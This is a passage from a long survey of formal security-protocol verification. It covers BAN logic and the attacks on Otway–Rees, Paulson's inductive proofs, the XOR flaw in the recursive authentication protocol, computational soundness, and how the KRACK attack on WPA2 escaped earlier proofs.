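Boyd and Mao's second attack is more damaging, because the weakness came from the BAN paper itself. Burrows and colleagues hoped the logic would show, among other things, whether a protocol encrypts something that could safely go unencrypted, and they thought Otway–Rees did. Bob's belief in the new key depends on his sharing Kbs with the server, on the freshness of Nb when it comes back in message 3, and on his trust in the server. The derivation never uses the fact that Nb was encrypted in message 2, so they remarked that it was "clear from the analysis" that Nb need not be encrypted there.

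Paulson shows step by step how the simplified protocol fails. In his version Na also does the work of M, and Alice's second nonce is Na′. Charlie is again a registered user:

1. A → C(B): Na, A, B, {Na, A, B}Kas
2. C → A: Nc, C, A, {Nc, C, A}Kcs
3. A → C(S): Nc, C, A, {Nc, C, A}Kcs, Na′, {Nc, C, A}Kas
4. C(A) → S: Nc, C, A, {Nc, C, A}Kcs, Na, {Nc, C, A}Kas
5. S → C(A): Nc, {Nc, Kca}Kcs, {Na, Kca}Kas
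6. C(B) → A: Na, {Na, Kca}Kas

Alice tries to reach Bob in step 1, and Charlie intercepts her message. In step 2 he starts a run of the protocol with her under his own name. In step 3 she follows the protocol and writes to the server, including a new nonce, Na′, which is now sent unencrypted. Charlie replaces it with Na, the nonce from her attempt to reach Bob. The encrypted names are Charlie's and Alice's, so the server makes a key for the two of them and returns Alice's copy with Na attached. Charlie sends her this copy as though it were Bob's answer. She recognises Na and accepts the key as one she shares with Bob, when Charlie holds it.

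Van Oorschot agreed that this was a real attack and put it down to an incorrect idealisation. When Bob receives {Nb, Kab}Kbs in the simplified protocol, he can tell that the key is fresh, that the server knows it, and that the server means it for one other person, but not who that person is. In the original protocol he could tell indirectly, because message 2 tied Nb to the names of Alice and Bob under encryption, and message 3 tied Nb to the key. Without the first tie, an analyst can't justify rewriting the key in message 3 as the statement "Kab is a good key for Alice and Bob".

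He proposed that analysts make that rewriting only if both the sender and the recipient can work out which two people the key is for. He also suggested dropping the subscript from Kab in formal analysis. The letters "ab" are a label for the human reader, not part of the key, and they make it easy to confuse the people who are supposed to share the key with those who end up sharing it.

The logic's inventors accepted the criticism of their idealisation. In *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols* (1996), Abadi and Needham admit to having been "rather bold in the idealization", perhaps through inexperience, and credit Mao and Boyd with explaining why the encryption is essential. The nonces served both as proof of freshness and as substitutes for names, but the BAN analysis accounted for only the first use. Since Charlie is an insider in both attacks, Abadi and Needham could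 have tried the defence that works against Lowe's attack, that the logic never covered dishonest participants, but they did not.

Their own repair puts both names in the server's reply, so nothing in messages 1 and 2 needs encrypting. Paulson (2001), in *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols*, confirmed with the proof program Isabelle that this version protects the key. His proof took 53 commands, compared with 88 for the original protocol. The repaired version is slightly weaker in that an intruder can pose as Bob to Alice, though without learning the key.

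Paulson had found the flaw in the BAN simplification before he knew of Boyd and Mao's work. He was trying to prove that each participant could rely on what they received, and his failure to prove one guarantee led him to the attack. One of his theorems does hold for the flawed version: if the server issues a key for two uncompromised users, and nobody leaks it by accident, the intruder never learns it. In the attack above, the server issues the key for Alice and Charlie, so the theorem does not apply. Paulson calls the theorem "worthless on its own". Alice also needs to know that the key she received was issued for her and Bob.

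The mechanical check of the BAN derivation had started from the idealised messages, so it could not have caught this mistake.

### What the later logics repaired

Gong, Needham and Yahalom published the first major extension, GNY, in 1990. It lets an analyst write that somebody has a key, and so state, and perhaps derive, that Alice believes Charlie has Kab. GNY also keeps unencrypted text in the analysis. According to Syverson and Cervesato, GNY let analysts express the fact that makes Nessett's premise absurd, but did not ensure that they could derive it or say formally that it contradicts a belief in the key.

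A more basic problem was that nobody could say precisely what a BAN proof established. In the original semantics, each participant's state includes a list of statements, and the participant believes exactly the statements on that list. Abadi and Tuttle (1991), in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication*, replaced this with a model of computation and treated belief as a form of knowledge limited by the participant's resources. Their logic is known as AT.

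Abadi and Tuttle also traced the dispute with Nessett to the definition of a good key. Burrows and colleagues had defined it as a key that nobody will ever discover except the two users and those they trust. The message-meaning rule requires only that nobody else *encrypts* with the key. Secrecy is one way to ensure this, but no rule checks whether the key is secret. Abadi and Tuttle redefined a good key by who uses it, and separated having a key from believing it to be good. They also removed part of the honest-participant premise from the rules by dropping the assumption that participants believe whatever they say. Analysts still had to choose the initial beliefs about keys. Syverson and Cervesato report that the published soundness proof for the new logic contained a mistaken assumption.

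Van Oorschot extended GNY in 1993 to cover Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a widely used method in which two people each contribute to a shared key. In 1994 he and Syverson published SVO, which combined all these logics into one. SVO has its own semantics and distinguishes signing keys from encryption keys.

SVO also removes idealisation as a first step. The analyst begins with the messages as the participants send them, states which parts each recipient can understand, and then states how the recipient interprets those parts. The analyst still has to decide whether Bob should interpret {Nb, Kab}Kbs as meaning that he shares a key with Alice. In SVO the analyst writes that decision down as a premise, which critics can challenge, whereas in BAN logic the analyst made it before the formal work began.

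### The evidence about model checkers

None of these repairs kept the BAN family at the centre of protocol research. Model checkers had proved good at finding attacks, and the University of Oxford's *Security Protocols* page, which describes the work that Lowe and others did with the FDR model checker, calls them "extremely effective". Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the protocols they broke had previously passed analysis in BAN logic.

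Paulson writes in *Proving Security Protocols Correct* that other protocols verified with BAN logic "have since been attacked". He gives Lowe's model checking as an example, citing the paper on the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol. Donovan, Norris and Lowe (1999) applied model checking to a collection of protocols in *Analyzing a Library of Security Protocols using Casper and FDR*. To get the missing number from work like theirs, someone would have to find out which of the protocols had a BAN proof, and whether each attack on those protocols contradicted the proof or lay outside its premises.

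Model checkers found bugs in at least one famous BAN-verified protocol, but the claim that they found bugs in "numerous" such protocols lacks support. The Otway–Rees failures don't support it, since Boyd and Mao found them without a model checker and Paulson encountered one of them again using a theorem prover.

### Why researchers moved on

Paulson lived through the decline, and his *The Descent of BAN* has a different emphasis. He mentions the false claim about Otway–Rees, and that an analyst could "verify" any protocol that broadcast its key unencrypted. But he also describes how researchers kept inventing logics, most of them more complicated than the original. Dietrich used one of these in a 1997 proof about SSL, the protocol that secured web connections. It allowed statements to lapse as well as accumulate, so Dietrich had to write out long lists of the facts that held at each step.

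BAN proofs were short enough to do by hand, and Paulson thinks that people who wrote their own were unlikely to reach an absurd conclusion, so he regards attempts to automate the original logic as pointless. Needham called BAN "the original and best". The more complicated logics needed automation, and it was often unclear what anyone gained from them.

Paulson and Needham had obtained a grant to develop a new authentication logic. Paulson noticed that people defended protocols informally by asking which step could have gone wrong first, and he built a method on that pattern. The method treats a protocol as the set of all sequences of events it allows. Needham encouraged him, although the approach was quite unlike BAN logic. Lowe's group at Oxford was already using a similar model. Both models include the intruder's moves, which BAN logic had left out, so an attack like Charlie's is a sequence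 of events that a program can find or a proof must rule out.

BAN logic kept some advantages over the new methods. Paulson compares the flawed Otway–Rees protocol with a version of another protocol, Yahalom, that he had deliberately changed so that an intruder could pass off an old key as new. BAN logic does not reveal the flaw in Otway–Rees, but it can deal with the one in Yahalom because its main strength is reasoning about freshness. The correct version of Yahalom relies on a subtle argument that uses a secret nonce to show that a key is recent. This argument can be expressed quite easily in BAN logic, but Paulson found it much more difficult in his own model.

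Needham eventually said that the logic was obsolete. Paulson reports this with some admiration, since few researchers would say it of one of their most important achievements. Others kept working with the logic. Yang and Li (2006), in *A Limitation of BAN Logic Analysis on a Man-in-the-middle Attack*, applied the original version to the Station-to-Station protocol and reported another limitation. Jacobs and Hasuo (2007) used a theorem prover to help build a BAN-like logic on an explicit model of runs, and tried it on Otway–Rees and other protocols. BAN logic was therefore not entirely abandoned, but after the mid-1990s it no longer set the direction of research.

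Analysts using newer tools have also reached different conclusions about Otway–Rees. Paulson proved guarantees for both Alice and Bob in a version that encrypts Nb. In a 2023 master's thesis, Holderbach used DY*, a framework for machine-checked protocol proofs, and found several attacks that let an adversary impersonate one or possibly both users. If both analyses are correct, they must differ in the exact protocol, formal model or specification.

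Paulson gives another example in which whether an attack works can depend on the model. Zhou and Gollmann designed a protocol for signing contracts, in which a trusted third party keeps evidence for both sides. Gürgens and Rudolph found that one signer could cheat by reusing an identifier after the third party had deleted its record of the first run. The attack fails in a typical formal model, which gives the third party unlimited storage. In practice the third party would probably keep an archive, so whether the attack works depends on how the third party settles disputes, which the protocol's description may not cover.

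The methods that replaced BAN logic kept its largest idealisation, the assumption that the intruder does not attack the cryptography. *Casper*, a University of Oxford program that prepares protocols for FDR, can show that a protocol has no attacks only under this assumption. Abadi and Tuttle made the same assumption in 1991 and named relaxing it as the obvious next step. More than a decade later, Paulson judged that protocol verification under perfect encryption was "essentially solved", and that many of the remaining hard problems concerned the weaknesses of particular ciphers.

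## The recursive authentication protocol: a valid proof and an unsuitable cipher

Unlike the protocols described so far, the recursive authentication protocol failed because of its encryption. Paulson used Isabelle to prove the protocol secure, assuming perfect cryptography, but its designers had suggested an encryption method that did not satisfy this assumption.

### Paulson's inductive method

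Paulson describes a protocol by giving rules for extending a list of events, called a trace. Nearly every event has the form "A sends X to B", and one trace may mix messages from many runs. Each step of the protocol has a rule. For example, if the trace contains a message of the right form addressed to Bob, Bob's reply may be added to the trace. The rule does not require the message to have come from Alice, because Bob can't know who sent it. It also does not require Bob to reply, so the traces include runs in which an intruder intercepts a message or Bob's computer is down.

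One more rule covers the attacker, whom Paulson calls the spy. He is a Dolev–Yao attacker who also holds the long-term keys of some unspecified set of compromised participants. Two operations define what he can do with a set of messages H:

- **analz H** is everything he can extract from H by splitting messages into their parts and decrypting those for which he has the key.
- **synth H** is everything he can build from H by joining parts together, adding names, and encrypting with keys he has.

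At any moment the spy may send anything in synth(analz H), where H is what he knew at the start plus all the traffic so far. These definitions assume perfect cryptography.

Paulson proves each property by mathematical induction, showing that it holds for the empty trace and that every rule preserves it. One such property is that the spy never learns the long-term key of an uncompromised participant. No step of the protocol sends such a key in a form that anyone could extract, and the spy cannot send one because he does not yet have one. The property therefore holds for traces of any length.

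### A chain of requests

The method suited the recursive authentication protocol, which has no fixed number of messages or participants. John Bull of the company APM invented it as a generalisation of Otway–Rees. When Alice contacts Bob, he may contact either the server or Charlie, who may contact somebody else, and so on until someone sends the accumulated requests to the server. The server then makes a separate session key (a key for one conversation) for each pair of neighbours in the chain. One key for everybody would have been simpler, but Alice's security with Bob would then have depended on Charlie, whom she may not know.

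The requests are protected by a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string that nobody can work backwards from. Each participant hashes the request together with the key they share with the server. The server repeats the calculation to check who made the request. With three participants, and leaving out the hashes, the messages in Paulson's version are:

1. A → B: A, B, Na
2. B → C: B, C, Nb, A, B, Na
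3. C → S: C, S, Nc, B, C, Nb, A, B, Na
4. S → C: {Kbc, B, Nc}Kcs, {Kbc, C, Nb}Kbs, {Kab, A, Nb}Kbs, {Kab, B, Na}Kas
5. C → B: {Kbc, C, Nb}Kbs, {Kab, A, Nb}Kbs, {Kab, B, Na}Kas
6. B → A: {Kab, B, Na}Kas

This omits a dummy key that Paulson added for the last participant to simplify the proofs. Each encrypted item in message 4 is a certificate containing a session key, the name of the other person who will have that key, and the recipient's nonce. Charlie takes his certificate and passes the rest back to Bob, who takes two and passes the last one to Alice.

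Paulson (1997), in *Mechanized Proofs for a Recursive Authentication Protocol*, proved two relevant properties. First, if a certificate giving Alice a key for use with Bob appears in the traffic, and neither of them is compromised, the spy never learns the key, even if everyone else in the chain is dishonest. Second, a stolen session key Kab does not help the spy find any others. If he can derive another key from the traffic and Kab, he could have derived it from the traffic alone. The analysis took about two weeks, and Isabelle ran the proofs in under three minutes.

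The analysis also improved the protocol. In the original, Bob could tell his two certificates apart only by their order of arrival, so an intruder could swap them and confuse him about which key he shared with whom. Paulson added the other person's name to each certificate, and Bull and his colleague Dave Otway accepted the change.

### A pad used twice

The original protocol encrypted session keys with the exclusive-or operation. In his formal model, Paulson also replaced this with encryption in general, reasoning that the protocol's correctness did not depend on the form of encryption as long as it was implemented properly.

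Exclusive-or, written ⊕, compares two strings of bits position by position. The result has a 0 where they agree and a 1 where they differ, so 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. Suppose 1011 is a session key and 0110 is a pad, a random string known only to the sender and the recipient. An eavesdropper who sees 1101 learns nothing about the key, because each of the sixteen possible four-bit keys would produce 1101 with some pad. The recipient recovers the key by applying the pad again, since 1101 ⊕ 0110 = 1011. This is the one-time pad, and it is perfectly secret if nobody uses the same pad twice.

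In the original protocol, the pad for Bob's certificates was a hash of his long-term key and his nonce. The server used it for both of his session keys. Let Kab be 1011, Kbc be 1100 and the pad, P, be 0110. The server sends:

- Kab ⊕ P = 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101
- Kbc ⊕ P = 1100 ⊕ 0110 = 1010

Anyone who sees both can combine them to get 1101 ⊕ 1010 = 0111. The pad cancels out, so this is also the value of Kab ⊕ Kbc. Charlie knows Kbc because he is supposed to share it with Bob, so he can recover Kab, the key meant only for Alice and Bob, by calculating 0111 ⊕ 1100 = 1011.

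This works for strings of any length because exclusive-or obeys four identities, which the Security Protocols Open Repository lists in its entry on *Bull's Authentication Protocol*:

- (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z = x ⊕ (y ⊕ z)
- x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x
- x ⊕ 0 = x
- x ⊕ x = 0

XOR is associative and commutative, so anyone can rearrange (Kab ⊕ P) ⊕ (Kbc ⊕ P) as (Kab ⊕ Kbc) ⊕ (P ⊕ P). Because P ⊕ P = 0 and XOR with 0 changes nothing, this leaves Kab ⊕ Kbc. Paulson's formal model doesn't include these identities. It treats two messages encrypted with Bob's key as separate objects, which the spy can't combine to remove the key.

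Peter Ryan and Steve Schneider found the flaw and published it in *An attack on a recursive authentication protocol: A cautionary tale* (1998). In a longer chain, the same calculation gives the exclusive-or of every pair of neighbouring keys, so a single known key reveals all the others. *Incorrect Implementation*, a short account of the attack, notes that all the certificates cross the network in public. An outsider who obtains any one session key can therefore do what Charlie does.

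Both properties that Paulson proved are false when the protocol uses this encryption. The proof is still valid because it applies only to encryption without such identities. Unlike in Lowe's attack, a small change to the encryption is enough to fix the problem. Paulson suggests hashing Nb + 1 instead of Nb to make the second pad, which would be secure with a good hash function.

*The Modelling and Analysis of Security Protocols*, a textbook, presents the case as an implementation that APM proposed for a protocol Paulson had verified, and calls his analysis "perfectly valid". This suggests that the flaw was introduced after the proof. But according to Paulson, the encryption was in the original description of the protocol, and he left it out of the formal model. The idealisation therefore removed an existing flaw, much as the BAN idealisation of the Needham–Schroeder protocol supplied a missing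 name. Paulson did describe the attack in the same report as the proofs, where he warned against assuming that a "verified" protocol is infallible. Because APM's encryption was only a proposal, the case is better evidence of what proofs can miss than of harm to users.

The obvious remedy is to add the four identities to the formal model. Paulson thought this could probably be done, but it would make the proofs longer and tie them to one form of encryption, so he preferred to verify the encryption separately. Other researchers worked on the identities. One paper that cites *An attack on a recursive authentication protocol* gives a procedure for deciding whether a protocol using exclusive-or is insecure, and another is about Maude-NPA, an analysis tool that takes equations of this kind into account.

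### The attacker's missing moves

Adding identities deals only with weaknesses that somebody has thought of. In *From Absence of Certain Vulnerabilities towards Security Proofs*, Backes and Schunter (2006) make this objection to every proof that assumes a Dolev–Yao attacker. They argue that such a proof covers only an attacker who follows a given list of rules, so it shows that certain attacks are impossible but not whether others exist.

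Their example is a protocol for a shopping program that travels from shop to shop collecting signed offers. Each offer includes a hash of the one before it, which is meant to stop a dishonest shop from altering earlier offers without the customer noticing. A researcher proved this property in Isabelle using Paulson's method. Others then found that a dishonest shop could send out its own shopping program carrying the beginning of the customer's chain of offers, get the earlier shops to sign new offers for it, and paste these into the customer's chain.

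The attack always succeeds and needs no codebreaking. Backes and Schunter blame the formal model, which had no rule for this move, and say the researcher did the proof well. They propose that protocol analysts keep a growing catalogue of attackers' capabilities and check each new protocol against it. They regard this as a stopgap until proofs can cover every attacker.

### From symbols to strings of bits

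Cryptographers already had a way to avoid listing the attacker's moves. In their computational model, messages are strings of bits, and the attacker is any program that runs in feasible time, which usually means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. A protocol is secure if every such attacker has a negligible chance of success. The usual proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the protocol could also break the encryption it uses.

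These proofs cover more attacks but are harder to get right, because people write them by hand and have to follow every way the actions of several machines can interleave. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner note in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks* (2008) that several fairly small systems with proofs of this kind were later broken.

In *Reconciling Two Views of Cryptography*, Abadi and Rogaway (2000) connected the two approaches. They start with formal expressions such as {0}K, the bit 0 encrypted with the key K. To find what an eavesdropper learns from an expression, they decrypt everything they can using keys recoverable from the expression itself, then replace each remaining encryption with a blank box. Two expressions are equivalent if the results match, apart from the names of the keys. For example, {0}K and {1}K are equivalent because each becomes a box, but the pairs ({0}K,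 K) and ({1}K, K) are not, because they reveal K, which lets an eavesdropper decrypt the bit.

Their theorem says that if two expressions are equivalent, an attacker with limited computing power can do at most negligibly better than guessing at telling the corresponding strings of bits apart. This kind of result, called computational soundness, lets an analyst reason about symbolic expressions in a formal model and draw conclusions about bits in the computational model.

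The theorem applies only to encryption that meets a stated definition of security, and APM's does not. If the server encrypts two messages with the same pad, an eavesdropper can tell whether the messages are identical by comparing the ciphertexts. Anyone who had checked this encryption against the theorem's conditions would have had to reject it.

The encryption must also hide the length of a message, and the expressions must contain no key cycles. A key cycle occurs when a key is encrypted with itself, or when K1 is encrypted with K2 and K2 with K1. The usual definitions of secure encryption cover only messages chosen by someone who does not know the key, so they don't guarantee security for a message that contains the key. The doctoral thesis *Formal Methods for the Analysis of Security Protocols* removes both restrictions, using a stronger computational model for key cycles and a more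 general class of logics for message length. Laud's *Computational soundness of formal encryption in the presence of key cycles* (2008) also addresses them.

A more serious limitation for protocols is that Abadi and Rogaway's theorem assumes an attacker who only listens. Charlie's attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol requires him to send messages, so the theorem does not cover it.

### The repaired Needham–Schroeder protocol

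Backes and colleagues extended the approach to active attackers by describing two versions of a cryptographic library. Such a library is a set of commands that a protocol can call to encrypt, sign or make a nonce. The ideal version keeps a database of messages and who knows each one, and does no actual encryption. A participant can read an encrypted message only if the database shows that they have the key. The real version uses actual encryption and sends strings of bits.

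Backes and colleagues proved that, except with negligible probability, some attacker using the ideal library could bring about anything that an attacker can bring about using the real one. A protocol that is secure with the ideal library is therefore secure with the real one. They did the proof by hand, and a full version runs to 68 pages. They encourage readers to double-check it, but nobody has to repeat it for each new protocol. The proofs about individual protocols involve no probabilities or limits on computing power, so automated tools should be able to handle them.

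The ideal library differs from earlier Dolev–Yao models, so Lowe's proof of his repaired protocol did not carry over directly. Backes and colleagues wrote a new proof, which covers any number of simultaneous runs and any changes an attacker could feasibly make to the bits. It assumes that the public-key encryption has chosen-ciphertext security, with small additions such as tags on encrypted messages. Chosen-ciphertext security means that an attacker learns nothing about the contents of an encrypted message even if somebody will decrypt any other message for him. It also prevents him from altering an encrypted message to produce another with related contents, the kind of tampering that Lowe had to assume was impossible.

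Another proof of the repaired protocol, from about the same time, showed that a weaker standard is not enough. Under chosen-plaintext security, the attacker may see encryptions of messages he has chosen but cannot get anything decrypted. Encryption that meets only this standard is secure under a published definition but unsuitable for this protocol. This difference is lost when a proof assumes perfect cryptography. The newer proofs specify which property the encryption needs, so a cryptographer can then try to prove that a particular encryption scheme has it.

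Backes and colleagues remark that nobody had broken a previously proved protocol when it used a standard encryption scheme that had its own security proof. This would suggest that assuming perfect cryptography had been fairly safe in practice. But the shopping protocol, which Backes had used as a counterexample two years earlier, seems to contradict the remark, because its flaw does not depend on the encryption. The remark is more plausible if it refers only to proofs whose formal model already includes everything the attacker can do apart from breaking the encryption.

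### Obstacles for exclusive-or, and finer models

Exclusive-or has proved harder to deal with. Backes and colleagues mention that the usual formal models of exclusive-or and of hash functions are not computationally sound in general. *Limits of the BRSIM/UC Soundness of Dolev-Yao-style XOR* (Backes and Pfitzmann, 2009) examines the problem for exclusive-or, and *The impossibility of computationally sound XOR* (Unruh, 2010) uses a simple example to show that no symbolic theory of exclusive-or is computationally sound.

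Part of the difficulty is that an equation can be false in the formal model but true of the actual bits. The model treats five different nonces as unrelated symbols, so no selection of them gives 0 when XORed together. But if the nonces are four-bit strings, some selection from any five always does. With 1011, 0110, 1100, 0101 and 1110, for example, 1011 ⊕ 0101 ⊕ 1110 = 0000. Similarly, any 129 strings of 128 bits include such a selection, and a computer can find it quickly.

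A formal model that includes the four identities is still useful for finding attacks, and would have exposed the flaw in APM's encryption, but it is less reliable when it finds no attack. The general impossibility result does not rule out results about restricted uses of exclusive-or, and research continued with *Moving the Bar on Computationally Sound Exclusive-Or* (Meadows, 2021).

Other researchers have made the formal models more detailed instead. Dax (2025), in *Advancing Security Protocol Verification*, observes that proofs often treat a hash function as perfectly random and impossible to reverse, although real hash functions have weaknesses that attackers can exploit. Dax arranged the possible properties of hash functions in a hierarchy and extended Tamarin, a leading verification tool, to explore it automatically, so that an analyst can find out which weaknesses would endanger a particular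 protocol. Dax also built more detailed models of authenticated encryption, which protects messages from being read or altered, and of key encapsulation, a public-key method for establishing a shared key. With these models, Tamarin found known and new attacks on real protocols.

These models resemble the catalogue that Backes and Schunter asked for. They cover more of the weaknesses of real cryptography, but someone still has to describe each weakness before the tool can check for it. The size of the model also matters. In the same thesis, one of the largest Tamarin models yet built revealed a severe authentication flaw in the Security Protocol and Data Model, a widely used industry standard. The published specification now includes a fix.

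### The mathematics underneath

A proof that an encryption scheme has chosen-ciphertext security is usually another reduction, showing that anyone who could break the scheme could efficiently solve some mathematical problem. RSA, for example, would be insecure if someone found a fast way to factor very large numbers. Nobody has proved that the problems behind public-key encryption are hard, but cryptographers believe they are, because many capable people have failed to find fast solutions.

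AI systems now look for cryptographic weaknesses too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing was good because the world was still choosing its next generation of algorithms, and problems that survived the new attacks would deserve more confidence.

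On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

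Three days earlier, US security agencies had confirmed that the discoveries affect some systems in use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI point out that the weaknesses have always existed. Any security proof that depends on the affected mathematics therefore had a weaker premise than people thought from the day it appeared. A proof like the one for the repaired Needham–Schroeder protocol can survive such a discovery because it applies to any encryption scheme with the required property. Engineers can replace the scheme with one based on other mathematics and keep the proof. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

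## WPA2 Wi-Fi: a proven handshake and the key reinstallation attack

The recursive authentication protocol failed because its designers encrypted two keys with one pad. The Wi-Fi protocol WPA2 (Wi-Fi Protected Access 2) failed in a similar way in 2017, although its designers had chosen good encryption and meant each pad to be used only once. Researchers had published proofs about how WPA2 sets up its keys and about the encryption that uses them, and the key reinstallation attack refuted none of these proofs.

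### From a password to an encrypted connection

When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network, it and the access point (in most homes, the router) already share a secret, which may come from the network's password. They use it to make a session key in an exchange known as the four-way handshake:

1. The access point sends the laptop a nonce.
2. The laptop makes its own nonce and calculates the session key from the shared secret and the two nonces. It sends its nonce to the access point, with a check value that only someone who has the session key can produce.
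3. The access point calculates the same session key and verifies the check value. It then sends the laptop an encrypted group key, which protects broadcasts to every device on the network, with another check value.
4. The laptop installs both keys and confirms this to the access point, which then installs the session key too.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) explain in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* that calculating a key and installing it are separate steps. After calculating the session key, a device must install it before using it to encrypt traffic. Installing the key also sets a counter, the packet number, to zero. The device adds one to this counter for each packet it sends.

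The encryption depends on this counter. The encryption works like a one-time pad, except that the device generates a new pad for each packet from the session key and the packet number. If a number repeats under the same key, the pad repeats too, and an eavesdropper can cancel it out as Charlie did in the recursive protocol. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2017) notes in *Falling through the KRACKs* that the counter can run to 2^48 before the devices need a new key. It should therefore never repeat unless something resets it.

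### The proofs and the reinstalled key

He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005) published the best-known proof in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*. (802.11i is the technical name for WPA2.) They wrote separate proofs for three parts of the system: TLS, the successor to SSL, which can set up the shared secret; the four-way handshake; and a shorter exchange that delivers new group keys. They then proved that the three parts still worked when combined. They showed, among other things, that the session key stays secret and that the laptop and the access point have correctly identified each other.

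The combination did not include the encryption that protects the traffic afterwards. Other researchers had proved theorems about that, and in outline the two kinds of result are:

- **Handshake:** if the attacker does not have the shared secret, the session key is secret and each party knows who the other is.
- **Encryption:** if the session key is secret and no packet number repeats under it, the attacker can neither read packets nor forge them.

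The encryption theorem has two premises, and the handshake theorem proves only one of them. Proving the other would require showing that the handshake never resets the packet number, but the handshake can reset it.

Wi-Fi messages often get lost, so the access point sends message 3 again if no confirmation arrives. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven in Belgium showed that an attacker within range could exploit this by holding back the confirmation. When the laptop received message 3 again, it reinstalled the same session key, as the standard allowed. This reset the packet number to zero, so the laptop reused its old pads. Vanhoef and Piessens named this the key reinstallation attack, or KRACK.

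The attacker could then decrypt and replay traffic without guessing the password. He could also forge messages in one direction with one of WPA2's three encryption methods, and in both directions with another. Green reports that the effect was worse on Android 6, where the second installation replaced the key with zeros. Windows and iOS refused the repeated message, although a device following the standard's description of the handshake would accept it.

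WPA2 was used worldwide. Cremers and colleagues point out that most consumer internet connections run over Wi-Fi, and that WPA2 is the only protection for traffic that TLS or a similar protocol does not also encrypt.

### Why the attack contradicted no theorem

Cremers and colleagues give three reasons why the 2005 proof could not have revealed the attack, each sufficient by itself. The formal model did not include the encryption of traffic. It also left out every counter except one for the group key. Finally, each exchange in the model ran straight from the first message to the last, whereas a real device can go back and handle a message again.

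A later proof, in Brzuska and Jacobsen's *A Modular Security Analysis of EAP and IEEE 802.11*, excluded the attack by definition. The paper analyses the handshake in a computational model where a participant sets its session key only once and ignores any message that arrives after it has accepted the key. These assumptions are natural if the question is whether the key is good, but a laptop that reinstalls its key violates them.

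*Ideal Key Derivation and Encryption in Simulation-based Security* (Kuesters and Tuengerthal, 2010) had analysed both the handshake and the most common form of WPA2 encryption. It proved composable properties of each, meaning that they still hold when the protocol is part of a larger system. This makes Green's diagnosis a little too strong. Green thinks the critical problem was that people had studied the handshake and the encryption closely in isolation, while apparently nobody had looked closely at how they connected. But Cremers and colleagues say that no earlier analysis, by any method, was detailed enough to capture the attack. A composition theorem combines formal models, so it cannot add a step that those models omit.

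Galois, a company that sells formal verification and so had an interest in the matter, defended the older work in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*. It argued that the proofs remained valid, that this behaviour had been left out of them intentionally, and that the models matched the standard as far as anyone knew. The last point is doubtful because, according to Cremers and colleagues, the 2005 proof includes a statement that the group-key number only rises, which is false of devices that follow the standard. The model was therefore wrong about one counter and did not cover the others.

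In the summary of their 2005 paper, He and colleagues say that the proof holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies". Sending a lost message again sounds like one, so a reader could easily have expected the proof to be broader than it was. Galois concedes that people who write proofs are tempted to announce that they have "proved this protocol secure" because they fear that the exact theorem will not interest anybody. If readers think a proof covers even slightly more than it does, they stop looking in places where flaws remain.

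### Repairs that needed repairing

Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures in 2017 but argued only informally that these would work. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes the Wi-Fi standard, adopted a slightly different countermeasure. In 2018 the two researchers found new variants of the attack that bypassed the IEEE's countermeasure as well as their own.

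Some of the variants used a power-saving feature to bring about a reinstallation. A sleeping laptop misses any change of group key, so the access point sends it the current one when it wakes, and the laptop installs it. Vanhoef and Piessens concluded that preventing reinstallations was "harder than expected" and recommended modelling the standard formally. The IEEE added further countermeasures to its next draft. Cremers and colleagues wrote that the only ground for confidence in that draft was "the hope that no one has found yet another attack variant".

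### A formal model with counters in it

Cremers and colleagues set out to provide a better one. The Wi-Fi standard runs to more than three thousand pages and describes much of a device's behaviour as state machines, which specify the states a device can be in and what moves it from one to another. The team formally modelled seven of these in the verification tool Tamarin: two for the four-way handshake, two for the group-key exchange, one for making new group keys and two for sleep mode. The model allows any number of laptops and access points, each with any number of sessions. It also has a queue for outgoing messages, so a device can write a message before it changes keys and encrypt it afterwards.

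They also relaxed the premise of perfect cryptography by adding a rule that an attacker who obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and the same packet number learns the key. In reality a repeated number usually reveals less, so a proof against this attacker covers weaker ones too. If they had kept perfect cryptography and proved separately that packet numbers never repeat under a particular key, the model would have missed an attacker who exploits a repetition under another key and uses what he learns to attack the first.

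Without the countermeasures, the formal model exhibits the key reinstallation attacks. Two countermeasures from Vanhoef and Piessens were enough for the proofs to go through. A device must not reset the packet number of a key that it is already using, and it must delete its group key before going to sleep. With both in place, Cremers and colleagues proved that:

- the shared secret, the session key and the group keys stay secret;
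- whenever one device completes a four-way handshake, the other has taken part in exactly one matching run, and the two agree on the shared secret, the session key and both nonces.

The second result uses Lowe's definition of authentication. The analysis has about 70 theorems, most of them intermediate steps. Tamarin proved all but three automatically, in about two hours. Nearly all of that time went on two theorems, which state that neither the laptop nor the access point ever repeats a packet number. Showing that packet numbers never repeat was also the most complicated part of proving the session key secret, and earlier verification attempts had ignored repetition.

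The new theorems also depend on assumptions. The session-key theorem assumes that the attacker does not have the secret from which the key is derived. On a home network with a single password, every guest has that secret, so the theorem does not cover attacks by one guest on another. The group-key theorem assumes that the attacker has compromised nobody on the network. Cremers and colleagues also assume that a single session never runs a four-way handshake and a group-key exchange at the same time, because they believe this is the intent of the standard.

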